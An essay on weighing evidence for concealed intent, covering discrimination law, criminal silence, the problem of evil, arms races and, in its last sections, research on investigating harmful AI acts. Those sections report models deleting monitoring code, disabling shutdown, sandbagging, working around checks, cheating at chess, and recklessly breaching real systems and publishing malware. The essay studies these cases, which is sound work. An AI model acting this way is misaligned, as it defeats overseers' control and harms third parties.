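Justice Clarence Thomas, in a concurring opinion joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disputed the prior itself. He argued that some of the country's largest employers have openly discriminated against people they regard as part of the majority. He also asked how a court could tell who is in the majority. Women are a majority of Americans and of nurses but a minority of construction workers, and black employees are a majority in Detroit but not in Michigan. Anyone who bases a prior on how often something happens in a group faces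 this problem, because the same person belongs to many groups and the frequency differs among them.

Thomas then said that the three-step framework has no basis in the text of Title VII. One of his objections was that courts must decide at the third step whether the stated reason was the true reason or a pretext, as if there could be only one reason. Title VII makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even one motivating factor among several. Suppose a manager dismisses a woman partly for frequent lateness and partly because of her sex. She can't show that the lateness was a pretext, because it was a real reason, but she has still suffered unlawful discrimination. The Court has held that the framework doesn't apply to cases of mixed motives, but an employee may not know which kind of case she has.

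His other main complaint concerns summary judgment, where a judge ends a case before trial because the facts leave nothing for a jury to decide. To reach a trial, an employee only needs to show a genuine dispute about the facts. But the Court describes the framework as requiring her to prove pretext by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. A judge who took this literally would require her to prove pretext before trial. If he thought there was a 40% chance of pretext, he might dismiss a case that a reasonable jury could have decided either way.

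Several appeal courts have since loosened the third step. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025) reports that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits cited the two justices when they did so. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit decided the case of Ahmed Ismael, who said that a Georgia sheriff's office had retaliated against him. The trial judge had dismissed his claim after finding that he hadn't shown pretext. Mondaq's *Beyond Burden Shifting* explains that the appeal court held this wasn't enough to end the case, and that the judge should also have asked whether all the evidence together would allow a jury to infer retaliation. This seems a clear improvement, because an employee who can't disprove the stated reason may still have plenty of other evidence.

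The Supreme Court has left the *McDonnell Douglas* framework in place. In January 2026 it refused to hear a former medical school dean who asked it to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*, and it did not require the other side to respond, according to the National Law Review's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. On October 5 it declined to hear two more cases, one of which asked whether an employee must disprove the employer's stated reason at all. The National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026) notes that criticism is nonetheless spreading among lower-court judges. In August 2026 Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit wrote that the framework was wrong "in more ways than one", although his court still had to apply it. Elletson (2026), in *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*, reports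 that the Supreme Court refused another case on October 19.

### Silence in criminal trials

Legal systems are more careful about drawing conclusions from the silence of a criminal defendant, who may go to prison, than from the silence of an employer, who may have to pay damages. They disagree about how careful to be with defendants.

In England and Wales, section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allows an adverse inference when a defendant relies at trial on a fact that he didn't mention when the police questioned him under caution or charged him, if he could reasonably have been expected to mention it then. The jury may draw whatever inference seems proper, but it can't convict him on that inference alone. The police have to warn suspects that silence may harm their defence, and a later amendment bars any inference from silence at a police station if the suspect had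 no chance to consult a solicitor.

Suppose a man says nothing to the police, then tells the jury a year later that he spent the evening of the burglary at his sister's house. The delay matters more here than the silence, because the jury may suspect that he made the story up in the meantime. If 20% of defendants with a true alibi fail to mention it to the police, compared with 60% of those who later present a false one, the delay triples the odds that his alibi is false.

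The conditions mostly exclude cases where this factor would be much smaller. A suspect who was ill, confused or didn't know what the police suspected him of might have kept quiet whether or not his alibi was true. Legal advice can have the same effect. If 90% of suspects follow a solicitor's advice to say nothing, and the rest behave as before, 92% of those with a true alibi and 96% of those with a false one will fail to mention it, so the factor drops from 3 to 1.04. English courts can still allow the inference when a solicitor advised silence, presumably because any suspect could otherwise avoid the section by asking for a solicitor. They consider whether the suspect genuinely and reasonably relied on the advice.

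Unlike English law, American law bars prosecutors and judges from inviting jurors to treat a defendant's failure to testify as evidence of guilt. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Griffin v. California* (1965), where a prosecutor had told the jury that the defendant must know how a murdered woman was injured but had not testified to deny or explain it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, and the Court thought that such comments penalised defendants for using this protection.

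The Court also doubted that the inference was reliable. An innocent defendant may stay silent because he is timid or easily confused under questioning, or because the prosecution could bring up his past convictions if he testified. Two justices dissented, partly because jurors will notice that the defendant hasn't testified whether or not anyone mentions it. They thought a judge's careful instruction might protect him better than leaving jurors to their own instincts.

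But the rule in *Griffin* would make sense even if silence were good evidence of guilt, because accuracy was not the Court's main concern. The rule protects people from pressure to help convict themselves. It also keeps the burden of proof on the state, which has far more power than the defendant and might otherwise rely on questioning him instead of investigating. These purposes explain why the Court allows adverse inferences from silence in civil cases, where the state isn't trying to imprison anyone. They also mean that the rule limits what a jury may use, and a neighbour or an employer can't use it to judge how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

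In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000), Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein defended the right to silence as a way to judge suspects more accurately. If silence counts against suspects, guilty ones have more reason to lie, and their lies make true stories less believable. Suppose that 40 of 100 suspects are innocent, and that all 40 tell the police a true story that nobody can check. If silence counts against them, the 60 guilty suspects all tell similar stories, and any one story has a 40% chance of being true. If it doesn't, 40 of the guilty might say nothing while 20 lie, and the chance rises to 67%. Guilty suspects who think they can lie without risk will lie under either rule, so the argument works only if many others would choose silence when it is safe, most likely because they fear that the police will catch them in a lie.

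## Repeated acts and agents who manage how they appear

The colleague never explains the deletion, and by the end of the year she has deleted five files. Each time, the team has looked for a reason and found none. In the original model, an unexplained deletion is 16.4 times as probable from a bad colleague as from a good one. If every deletion counted as much as the first, five of them would multiply the odds that she is bad by about 1.2 million. A 10% chance that she is bad would become odds of 133,000 to one that she is.

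That number is too large to believe, because the multiplication ignores the chance that one hidden reason explains several of the deletions.

### The cumulative argument from evil

Some arguments against God's existence rely on accumulated evidence in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which each evil that seems unjustified is slight evidence against God's existence. There are a great many such evils, so the argument is that together they are strong evidence, and that God probably does not exist. Someone who accepts this argument can concede that Rowe's fawn proves little by itself.

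According to the encyclopedia, Timothy Perrine and Stephen Wykstra object to the first step. Evidence often counts against a hypothesis by eliminating some versions of it. More evidence of the same kind then doesn't count further against the hypothesis, because the remaining versions predict it. Sunrise, for example, is evidence against the theory that the earth goes round the sun, since it eliminates the version in which the earth always keeps the same side facing the sun. The versions in which the earth also spins predict a sunrise every day, so tomorrow's won't count against them.

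Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, apply this to Paul Draper's story about two aliens who watch life evolve on earth. Natty thinks nothing behind the universe cares how creatures fare, and Theo believes in God. Both have seen how few seeds grow into plants. When the first creatures that can feel pain appear, Natty expects them to do as badly as the plants did, while Theo expects God to treat them better. Natty is right, and Draper thinks she will be right again at each later stage.

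Perrine and Wykstra reply that Theo can learn. She began as a naive theist, thinking we can easily see which goods God cares about and how they are connected to suffering. After her first failure, she should think it more likely that many of these connections are hidden, and that God values a world with regular laws in which new forms of life resemble the old. From then on, her predictions are much the same as Natty's. In their illustration, the probability of naive theism drops from 48% to 0.1%, and that of a moderately sceptical theism rises from 0.1% to 48%.

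Those figures favour Theo too much, because all the probability that naive theism lost went to another kind of theism and none went to Natty's view. Draper objects to this with an example about urns, and Buchak supplies numbers for it in *Learning not to be Naïve*. Somebody draws balls from one of four urns, each equally likely. In urns 1, 3 and 4, 90% of the balls are yellow, and in urn 2 only 0.3% are. One theory is that the balls come from urn 1 or 2, and its rival is that they come from urn 3 or 4. After one yellow ball, defenders of the first theory should favour urn 1, but the probability of the theory itself should fall from 50% to 33.4%.

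If we put the ball back and draw another yellow one, the theory's probability falls only to 33.3%, and further yellow draws hardly change it. So Perrine and Wykstra are right that later evidence of the same kind may have almost no effect, and Draper is right that the drop caused by the first piece lasts. The size of that drop depends on how probable the surviving version of the theory was to begin with. Suppose naive theism starts at 48%, sceptical theism at 2% and Natty's view at 50%. If the evidence eliminates naive theism and the other two predict it equally well, theism as a whole falls from 50% to about 4%.

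Buchak thinks Theo might still be entitled to keep the probability within theism, depending on how she learned that the naive version was false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a friend is in town, and if he is, he is equally likely to be in any of five coffee shops, two of them Starbucks. If we look in both Starbucks and he isn't there, the chance that he is in town falls to 37.5%. If we instead learn that he hates Starbucks, we can also rule out both branches, but the chance that he is in town should stay at 50%, because we have learned only about where he would be if he were in town.

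Buchak doesn't decide which case the discovery of evil resembles, but it looks more like searching the coffee shops. Theo found out that naive theism was false by checking its predictions against the world, and if the first creatures had flourished, she would have counted that in favour of God. The other case would apply if she had worked out beforehand, from the idea of God alone, that his reasons would usually be hidden.

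A theist also needs independent evidence that God's reasons would be hidden, as Perrine and Wykstra's example from physics shows. Suppose one physicist thinks matter is continuous and another thinks it is made of grains. Every time somebody cuts a sample more finely and finds no grains, the second physicist's view seems less likely. But in the late nineteenth century Lord Rayleigh calculated that a film of olive oil on water was about a billionth of a metre thick. If there are grains, they must be far too small to cut between, so the failure to find any with a knife is no evidence against them. Rayleigh's measurement did not depend on the failed cutting.

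### Five deletions

The team's earlier model had only two kinds of colleague, good and bad, and five unexplained deletions made the good kind very unlikely. Suppose we add a second kind of good colleague. Most good colleagues rarely have a confidential reason to delete a file, but a few work with the lawyers and have one on 80% of occasions. The team's search never finds these reasons. On the other 20% of occasions, a colleague who works with the lawyers deletes the file by mistake 2% of the time, like any good colleague, so the chance of an unexplained deletion is 0.804 per occasion. As before, the chance is 0.46 for an ordinary bad colleague and 0.028 for an ordinary good one.

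Before the first deletion, the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the colleague is an ordinary bad one, an 89% chance that she is an ordinary good one, and a 1% chance that she is one with hidden reasons. The first four columns of the table show what happens if she deletes a file without explanation on every occasion.

| Unexplained deletions in a row | Ordinary bad | Ordinary good | Good with hidden reasons | "Bad" if some bad colleagues always delete |
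|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 58% | 32% | 10% | 61% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 79% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.1% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 38% | almost 0 | 62% | 71% |
| 10 | 4% | almost 0 | 96% | 78% |

The first two deletions count heavily against her because they make it very unlikely that she is an ordinary good colleague, but the third counts in her favour. By then she is almost certainly either an ordinary bad colleague or one with hidden reasons, and an ordinary bad colleague deletes files only about half the time. An ordinary bad colleague would delete five in a row 2% of the time, compared with 34% for one with hidden reasons. The chance that the latest deletion was justified also rises, from 23% after one deletion to 63% after five.

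This result depends on including an unusual good agent but no unusual bad one, so it is not evidence that people clear their names by misbehaving more often. In the last column, one of the ten percentage points for "bad" goes to a bad colleague who deletes a file at every chance, which makes her rate of unexplained deletions 0.91. The total for "bad" is then 71% after five deletions instead of 38%, and 78% after ten instead of 4%. It keeps rising because no other kind of colleague deletes files as regularly.

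The starting probabilities matter as much as the list. If the team gives the colleague with hidden reasons a starting probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, and returns the difference to the ordinary good colleague, five deletions leave an 86% chance that she is bad. The choice between 0.1% and 1% hardly affects the result after one deletion, but largely determines it after five. Few people could say from experience whether one colleague in a hundred or one in a thousand has such reasons.

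A story invented to fit the evidence should start with a very low probability. Perrine and Wykstra describe a student who sees Wykstra at a midweek Mass and decides that he is a Roman Catholic. The student then learns that Wykstra teaches at Calvin, a Protestant college, and takes communion every Sunday at a Christian Reformed church. To save his theory, the student adds that the Vatican has sent Wykstra to sow division among the Reformed. This fits everything he has seen, but from the start it was far less probable than Wykstra simply being a Catholic. The explanation offered by the colleague's friend should also start with a very low probability if he first mentions the lawyers after the fifth deletion. If the team already knew that she worked with them, it could reasonably have started with a 10% probability that she had hidden reasons, and then five deletions would leave only a 6% chance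 that she is bad.

Anyone who considers a good agent with hidden reasons should also consider an evil one with hidden reasons. Morriston (2014), in *Skeptical Demonism*, imagines someone who believes that a perfectly malicious being rules the universe. When critics point to all the good in the world, this believer replies, like the skeptical theist, that we shouldn't expect to understand the demon's reasons for permitting it. Morriston thinks that neither defence succeeds. At the least, the skeptical theist needs some other ground for giving God a higher prior probability than the demon, since both would have hidden reasons.

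### Evils that history leads us to expect

Callahan has another argument against adding up evils one at a time. Meredith, who thinks that God may exist, learns that her sister Isabel has been the victim of a violent crime. She already knows that 20% of people like Isabel suffer such crimes. If there is no God, the chance that Isabel would be one of them was 20%. If God exists, he might have stepped in, but he also existed during the earlier crimes and permitted enough of them to produce the 20% figure. Unless Meredith has some reason to think that he would treat Isabel differently, she should put the chance at about 20% either way, so the crime is no evidence against God.

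Callahan argues that God's freedom to act differently in the future makes Meredith's estimate less certain but gives her no reason to lower it, because God might permit more crimes than before as easily as fewer. A critic might appeal instead to God's love, but Meredith's idea of what a loving God would permit should already take account of what he has permitted, if he exists.

The same reasoning applies to Rowe's fawn. We already know of countless animals whose suffering seems pointless, so if God exists, he evidently doesn't make his reasons plain in such cases, and we should expect another puzzling death. Callahan concludes that further routine evils don't strengthen the evidence against God, at least for people who know some history.

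The argument is sound, but Meredith can treat Isabel's case as neutral only because she has already taken the crime statistics into account. If she never asked whether a loving God would permit so many crimes, she still has to, and Callahan agrees that the argument leaves that question open. The argument also allows surprising events to count as evidence. Callahan says a new flood that destroyed the whole world would be strong evidence against God, because many believers think he has promised not to allow one.

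Even if each evil is neutral evidence on its own, all the evils together might not be. Callahan borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum in which somebody picks one of 24 shapes at random, half of them to the left of a line. Learning that the shape is large leaves the chance that it is on the left at one in two, and so does learning that it is square, that it is white, or any two of these facts. Learning all three raises the chance to two in three. An atheist could argue in this way from the whole pattern of suffering, but she would have to say what about the pattern counts against God, and could not rely on the number of cases.

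By Callahan's reasoning, a manager who has long known that the colleague deletes a file every Friday learns nothing from next Friday's deletion. He should keep whatever opinion of her he formed from the earlier deletions, but he can't infer that they are harmless.

### Acts that someone has picked out

The result of the five-deletion example depends on the team having seen everything she did. If she also left the file alone on another occasion, that would count against the idea that she nearly always has a hidden reason. After four unexplained deletions and one occasion when she left the file alone, the chance that she is an ordinary bad colleague is 75%, compared with 38% after five deletions in a row.

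Suppose a rival of hers reads through the drive's record for the whole year and brings the team five unexplained deletions, without mentioning that she had 200 chances to delete a file. An ordinary good colleague, with a rate of 0.028, would on average make five or six unexplained deletions in 200 occasions, by mistake or for reasons nobody found. The chance that a rival could find at least five is 66% if she is good and practically 100% if she is bad. Leaving aside the more unusual agents, his list has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 and raises the chance that she is bad from 10% to 14%.

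His list could even clear her. A bad colleague would have produced about 92 unexplained deletions in 200 occasions, so five is remarkably few if the team knows that the rival searched the whole record and would have reported every case he found. The list is weak evidence against her only if he would have stopped at five anyway. The team should therefore ask him how many occasions he looked at and what would have made him leave a case out.

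A selector needn't be hostile to have this effect. A newspaper that reports on a company only when something goes wrong leaves its readers in much the same position as the rival leaves the team. People who remember only the odd incidents are in a similar position.

Searching one person's whole life for suspicious acts weakens the evidence against them, but checking many people on one occasion each does not. Suppose an auditor checks one occasion for each of 1,000 colleagues and names everyone with an unexplained deletion. He will name 46 of the 100 bad colleagues and about 25 of the 900 good ones. The chance that any particular person on his list is bad is therefore 65%, the same as when the team considered only one colleague.

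Perrine and Wykstra make the related complaint that Draper supports his argument with only a few armchair generalisations about pain and pleasure. They want to know, for instance, what percentage of baby ants die young compared with fawns, and how many minutes of intense pain most people suffer compared with minutes of well-being. We can't answer these questions by listing terrible cases. For the same reason, believers who collect answered prayers need to count the unanswered ones too.

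### Good behaviour that is worth faking

So far, the colleague's acts have depended on her character and her reasons but not on who was watching. Suppose bad colleagues discover that the team reads the drive's record, and so delete files without a justifying reason only 5% of the time instead of 50%. An unexplained deletion is then only about twice as likely from a bad colleague as from a good one, so it raises the chance that the colleague is bad from 10% to only 18%. Good behaviour also becomes less informative, because almost everyone now behaves well.

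An agent who knows that others are judging it can behave well until it pays not to. Suppose that what a bad colleague really wants is to destroy a list of clients, which would be worth 10 points to her, and that leaving an ordinary file alone costs her half a point. She will happily leave a dozen files alone if this means she still has access to the drive when the list appears on it. A good colleague would leave them alone as well. Her spotless record has a Bayes factor of 1, however long it gets, until there is an occasion on which misbehaving would have been worth the loss of everyone's trust. (The same difficulty arises if an AI model can recognise that it is being tested.)

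To tell the two apart, the team needs an act that a good colleague would do and a bad one would refuse. For example, the team could ask the colleague to give up her permission to delete files. Suppose the team's trust is worth 4 points to either kind of colleague, because it brings better projects. A good colleague who gives up the permission loses 1 point, since she will have to ask the IT department to delete files for her. A bad one loses the 10 points she hoped to get from destroying the list. Only the good colleague gains more from the team's trust than she loses, so she accepts and the bad one refuses.

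The test would fail if the team's trust were worth 12 points, because the bad colleague would then accept too. It could also fail because a good colleague whose job involves clearing out files every day might lose 6 points by giving up the permission, and so refuse. The test depends on how much more a bad agent loses by an act than a good one does, so an act can involve a large loss and still reveal nothing about the agent.

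### What states can learn about each other

Governments face this problem when a rival enlarges its army without giving a convincing reason. The rival may be planning to attack, or it may fear being attacked. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how fear can produce a spiral. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Like the colleague who often has hidden reasons, the frightened state keeps repeating the act. It arms year after year, just as an aggressive state would, so the tenth annual increase is much weaker evidence of aggression than the first.

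A state's reassuring words are weak evidence of its intentions, since an aggressor would say them too. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is a leading account of how costly acts can reassure other states. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo cites it in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and calls an act costly if it uses up substantial resources that the state can't recover or severely limits what the state can do later. Examples are withdrawing from a foreign war and joining a binding international organisation. Limits on later action are usually more informative than spent resources, because a state loses more by accepting them if it planned to use the freedom it gives up.

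Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic politics is a reliable guide to what it intends. His policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives the reasons. Great powers seldom make large cuts in their arms, because doing so would leave them vulnerable. They can't show that they are peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, because they need a mixture. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 also could not agree which weapons were defensive. International institutions can't force powerful members to obey the rules. Aggressive states have reason to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may try to look aggressive to deter attack.

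These are good reasons to think certainty is out of reach, but Rosato's point about arms cuts also shows why such cuts would be informative. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. Suppose also that a peaceful state would make deep cuts 10% of the time, despite the danger, and an aggressive one only 1%. If the rival makes such cuts, the chance that it is peaceful rises from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 48%. Rosato is right that governments will usually lack this evidence, but they shouldn't dismiss it when they get it, or read much into its absence.

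His strongest argument is that intentions change. New leaders come to power, and old ones change their minds when the balance of power shifts or a new technology appears. Suppose a government is 90% sure its rival is peaceful, and that each year a peaceful rival has a 5% chance of becoming aggressive. If aggressive states never become peaceful again, the government's confidence ten years later should be only 54%, even if it has seen nothing alarming. A costly act of reassurance therefore loses value over time, unless it also limits what later leaders can do. The colleague's team has less need to worry about this, since a person's character usually changes more slowly than a government.

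Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China continues to rise. His premises don't support a conclusion that strong, because two governments that can't be certain of each other's intentions may still have enough evidence to make some agreements worth the risk. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) includes responses to Rosato from Kydd and three other scholars, published in the same journal. In a later book, Rosato argues that even states with a reputation for trusting each other did not, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. But leaders who stayed suspicious may have had too little evidence, or they may have failed to use the evidence they had.

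Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that leaders often fail to use it. She studied how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration judged Soviet intentions, and how Britain judged those of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials, she examined whether observers relied mainly on costly acts, military capabilities, or whatever their own beliefs and organisations led them to notice. The third explanation, which she calls selective attention, fitted the three cases best.

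On this account, leaders interpret a rival's acts through their own theories and expectations, and give special weight to vivid information, such as impressions from meeting its leaders. Intelligence services concentrate on military inventories, which they have spent years learning to analyse. Those who already distrust a rival are less likely to find its costly concessions reassuring. They may think the concessions are a trick, or that the rival made them only to save money.

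Some of this disagreement could be reasonable. Suppose two officials both start at 50% and both think a peaceful rival would make deep arms cuts 10% of the time. One thinks an aggressive rival would do so 1% of the time. The other believes the rival's economy is failing and puts the figure at 5%. After the cuts, the first official should be 91% confident that the rival is peaceful and the second only 67%. Jervis similarly observed that people draw different conclusions from the same costly act because they disagree about what usually goes with it. But both officials should become more confident, whereas Yarhi-Milo's account allows for some who don't change their minds at all.

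She did not try to establish whether the observers were right about their rivals, so her findings don't show which signs work best. Still, relying on personal impressions is clearly risky, because a leader who was planning a war could easily act friendly at a summit and would have every reason to do so. Intelligence services that count weapons are harder to mislead with friendliness, but they can easily mistake a frightened state for an aggressive one, since both buy weapons.

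## Finding out why an AI system did something harmful

People who investigate an AI model can often return it to a point shortly before it acted, edit what it had seen, and run it again a hundred times to see whether it acts differently. An intelligence service can't rerun a rival government's decision to arm in this way. Investigators can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts.

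A harmful act by a model has many possible causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by AI safety researchers, gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, the company could simply require a person's approval before the model deletes anything. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way round that rule, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

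The essay counts a bad act as misalignment if the system knew it went against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. Some cases fit neither description well. A model might habitually dismiss signs that it is doing harm, so that it never quite realises what it is doing. Nobody intended it to have this habit, but calling the harm a mistake would leave out what is wrong with the model.

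### Early claims of scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared early reports that AI models were "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people were entranced, but her trainers had not worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

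Summerfield and colleagues think the research on scheming relied too much on striking anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and lied to him by claiming to be blind, usually without mentioning that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lacked a proper comparison. One, on models that cheat at chess, counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent, though it might just have been a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Other studies told a model to pursue a goal at all costs, gave it a conflicting instruction, and treated its wavering as a sign of danger. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless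 story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way when it learns that another is better.

Lastly, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". A model can play many roles, and an actor who convincingly threatens people on stage has not shown that he would do so at home. They are also cautious about the chain of thought. In one line of research, models often changed their answers when researchers gave them a hint, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

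Some people think scheming is so dangerous that we should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't change how we assess the evidence for it. A company can still take precautions, just as the team could back up the shared drive.

These objections are strongest against invented scenarios that leave a model few other ways to reach its goal. They don't show that models never scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that the objections show this. Since then, models have also done harmful things outside such scenarios, so researchers have had real incidents to explain.

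### Incidents that users report

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for real incidents in screenshots and shared conversations that people had posted on X. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. An AI model discarded all but 183,420, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

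To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned, covert or both, and scheming had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary malfunction. The researchers told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They called the results "scheming-related" because many involved misaligned or covert behaviour but not both, as when a model openly ignores an instruction.

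The only incident to score 8 involved an AI agent that submitted code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which weren't designed to produce anything like this. That makes it less likely that the agent was just following instructions, but doesn't show what it was trying to achieve.

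Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter standard would have removed most of them. On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as two human experts agreed with each other. This shows that Claude applied the standard much as people would, but neither Claude nor a person can rerun a conversation from a screenshot. The method would also miss any model that successfully hid its actions, because nobody would have posted about them.

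The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may also have been giving AI agents more work, and so more chances to malfunction.

### Testing explanations by changing the situation

In 2026 researchers began to describe a more direct method, which they call model forensics or model incrimination. *Why did my model do that* aims to make it possible to incriminate or exonerate a model caught doing something suspicious. In *Model Incrimination*, investigators first read the chain of thought to form hypotheses about what drove the act. They then change a detail that would matter under only one hypothesis and see whether the act changes, as the team could with the colleague's second file. Even a misleading chain of thought can help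 with the first step by suggesting what to test.

The second file gave the team only one new decision to learn from, whereas investigators can rerun a model many times. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model deleted its monitoring code to escape oversight and a 95% chance that it was confused. Investigators add a note explaining what the code is for and run the model again. Suppose a confused model would now delete the code in 10% of runs, and a model trying to escape oversight would delete it in 80%. One more deletion would raise the chance that the model was trying to escape to 30%. A hundred runs would produce roughly ten deletions if it was confused and eighty if it was trying to escape, which would leave little doubt about the explanation.

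*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers asked the model to add an automatic check to some software and then save a small file to the project. The check blocks anyone from saving until the software is free of a common kind of programming error, and the software already contained a great many of these errors. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13% of runs.

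The model's chain of thought suggested a motive, with remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". It also contained what looked like rationalisations, such as the claim that the model's approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers hypothesised that the model was avoiding effort. If so, it should use workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix. They reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly.

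This fits laziness, but it might also fit a misunderstanding. A model that thought a huge repair went beyond its small task would also be more willing to fix the errors when there were fewer of them. The researchers tested for misunderstanding by describing the situation to the model as if it were an outsider and asking what to do. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. This is good evidence against a misunderstanding, provided that the model reads the instructions the same way as an outsider as it does in the middle of the work.

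The researchers then asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to cover up its workaround. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. They never saw the model choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honestly fixing the errors.

They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model may have recognised the review as a test or found the choice confusing. It may also have known that the user would disapprove and still been unwilling to hide anything, as people sometimes are when they break a rule.

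The cover-up test found nothing, which is strong evidence that the model didn't know it was doing wrong only if the test would probably have found a cover-up had the model known. Suppose the researchers initially thought there was a 30% chance that it knew. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to 4% if the test would expose such a model 90% of the time, but only to 26% if it would expose one 20% of the time.

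### Models that turned out to be confused

The same essay lists ten worrying acts for which researchers later found explanations it describes as benign. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even when researchers had told them not to. This looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting it. Summerfield and colleagues had suspected something similar when they discussed conflicting instructions.

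In another case, DeepSeek R1 did worse on a maths test after reading that its developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored too well. It might have underperformed in order to be deployed. But in its chain of thought, it often treated the document as an instruction to do badly, as if the researchers had mentioned the consequences to tell it what they wanted. Researchers still disagree about whether confusion can fully explain similar behaviour by OpenAI's o3.

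Making an instruction clearer doesn't always show whether a model was confused or had a bad aim, because a model with a weak tendency to keep itself running might also obey a firmer order. An investigator who tries enough edits will probably find one that makes almost any misbehaviour disappear. The result is more convincing if she chose the edit in advance because it should change the behaviour under only one of the explanations.

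*Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence for such claims, recommends that researchers list two to five other explanations for the behaviour they are studying, such as role-play, confusion or a loss of ability. It also recommends reporting how often the behaviour occurs, and whether the evidence concerns only what the model does or also what causes it. These rules would be just as useful to someone who thinks a model is innocent.

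The essay collects its ten cases to show that suspicious behaviour can have harmless causes, so they are not a fair sample of harmful acts. Calling some of them "benign" is also generous. In one, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions because its drive to complete tasks outweighed the risks. Anthropic, its developer, now classes similar conduct by that model as recklessness, which it considers a form of misalignment.

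### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected them by mistake. The models' chains of thought often described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic therefore called the incidents closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have believed that their targets were part of the exercise.

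The company withdrew this explanation in September. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models recklessly kept pursuing their tasks even when this could do harm, and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to check it for threats. The isolation probably limited the damage, but the model's conduct was no less reckless.

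To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the investigators showed each result it had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning after only three of its actions, or about 1%.

That gap probably overstates the bias. The testers had told the original model that it was offline, which gave it a good reason, one the copies lacked, to think that a realistic website was fake. But evidence that it was online kept accumulating, and a careful reasoner would have become more doubtful of what the testers had said. The model instead became less doubtful. The investigators paused the record at various points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility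 in up to 88% of answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the software.

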